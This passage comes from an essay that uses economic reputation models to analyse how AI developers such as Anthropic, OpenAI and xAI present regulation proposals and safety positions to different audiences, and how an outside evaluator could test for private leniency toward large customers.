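This is what Bar-Isaac and Deb's model predicts for conduct that everyone can see. But the manager's compromise lasts only if each director values it more than half as much as his favourite option. Amodei's compromise may not meet that condition. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic, while some of the company's safety critics want far more than a slower pace. If Amodei keeps to a position that pleases neither side, the simplest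 explanation is that he believes in it.

OpenAI's compromise is vaguer. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier that developers use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of ability (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The post of November 30 backs the measure but, as Constantin points out, does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't.

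A firm that earns most while its audiences are unsure what it wants benefits from being vague. If OpenAI named a limit on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, a low one would alarm people who want faster progress and a high one would alarm people who fear it. OpenAI has a respectable reason for not naming a limit, since it says that society must decide. Its motive should become clearer once governments or rivals ask it for a figure. A developer that sincerely wanted a limit would suggest one, at least as a basis for discussion, while one that profited from ambiguity would keep finding reasons to wait.

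The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is the best candidate for private catering, because its terms seemed weaker than the company's public position. Ordinary bargaining could also explain the difference. If Congress published every draft that a company sent it, companies would have no reason to cater in private, and their private proposals should move closer to their public ones. They would still bargain, however, and offer less than they had asked for.

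In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and the evaluators had begun work by the end of November. This step makes Anthropic's conduct easier to see, which is consistent with the model, in which the manager earns more when both directors can see everything. The access would help most if the evaluators could tell every audience the same thing.

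### Developers that choose one audience

A developer can also stop trying to please everyone. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closest to this. It launched its chatbot Grok in 2023 as one that would answer questions most other systems refused, as a firm does when it wants to seem permissive. Microsoft signaled the opposite in November 2025, when it promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would remain under human control.

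Sam Altman has tried to distinguish OpenAI by warning against letting a few powerful companies control AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports a belief that he was referring to Amodei. An audience that fears concentrated power may dislike a strict developer and a reckless one equally, so this appeal doesn't fit on a scale from strict to loose.

These positions may reflect what the people in charge believe. Musk complained about overcautious chatbots before xAI had one to sell. A position chosen for its audience should change when the audience does. If xAI came to depend on hospitals and banks and began to advertise its restrictions, that would suggest its earlier conduct was meant to build a reputation. If it kept its old image and lost their business, belief would be the better explanation.

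### Large customers who return

Like the rating agency in Frenkel's model, an AI developer could be lenient with its biggest customers by exempting them from its rules without the public knowing.

Anthropic refused to do this for the Pentagon, but the model doesn't clearly predict that it would have agreed. In the earlier example, the agency lost 2 in trust with each lenient act and would have gained 50 by convincing every issuer that it was lenient. On those numbers, leniency is worthwhile only towards a customer that accounts for more than 4% of future business. The Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue was well below that, even with the hypothetical 1% from contractors. The refusal could therefore reflect the incentives in the model, sincere belief, or both.

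The prediction applies better to large companies that build products on a developer's model and pay for it every month. Developers don't publish how often they relax their rules for such customers, or how strictly they enforce them against smaller ones. Leniency towards a large customer would not prove much by itself, because a bank with its own compliance department may need less supervision than an anonymous user, and a developer that cared only about this month's income would also favour whoever paid the most.

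An outside evaluator could test whether a developer is building a private reputation for leniency by comparing how it treats two customers of the same size, one with a single large project and one that will renew its contract every year. A developer that only wanted the fee would be equally lenient to both, and one that judged customers by risk would decide based on what they planned to do. Only a developer building such a reputation would favour the returning customer. The evaluator would need access to the developer's records of exemptions but would not have to publish any customer's name.
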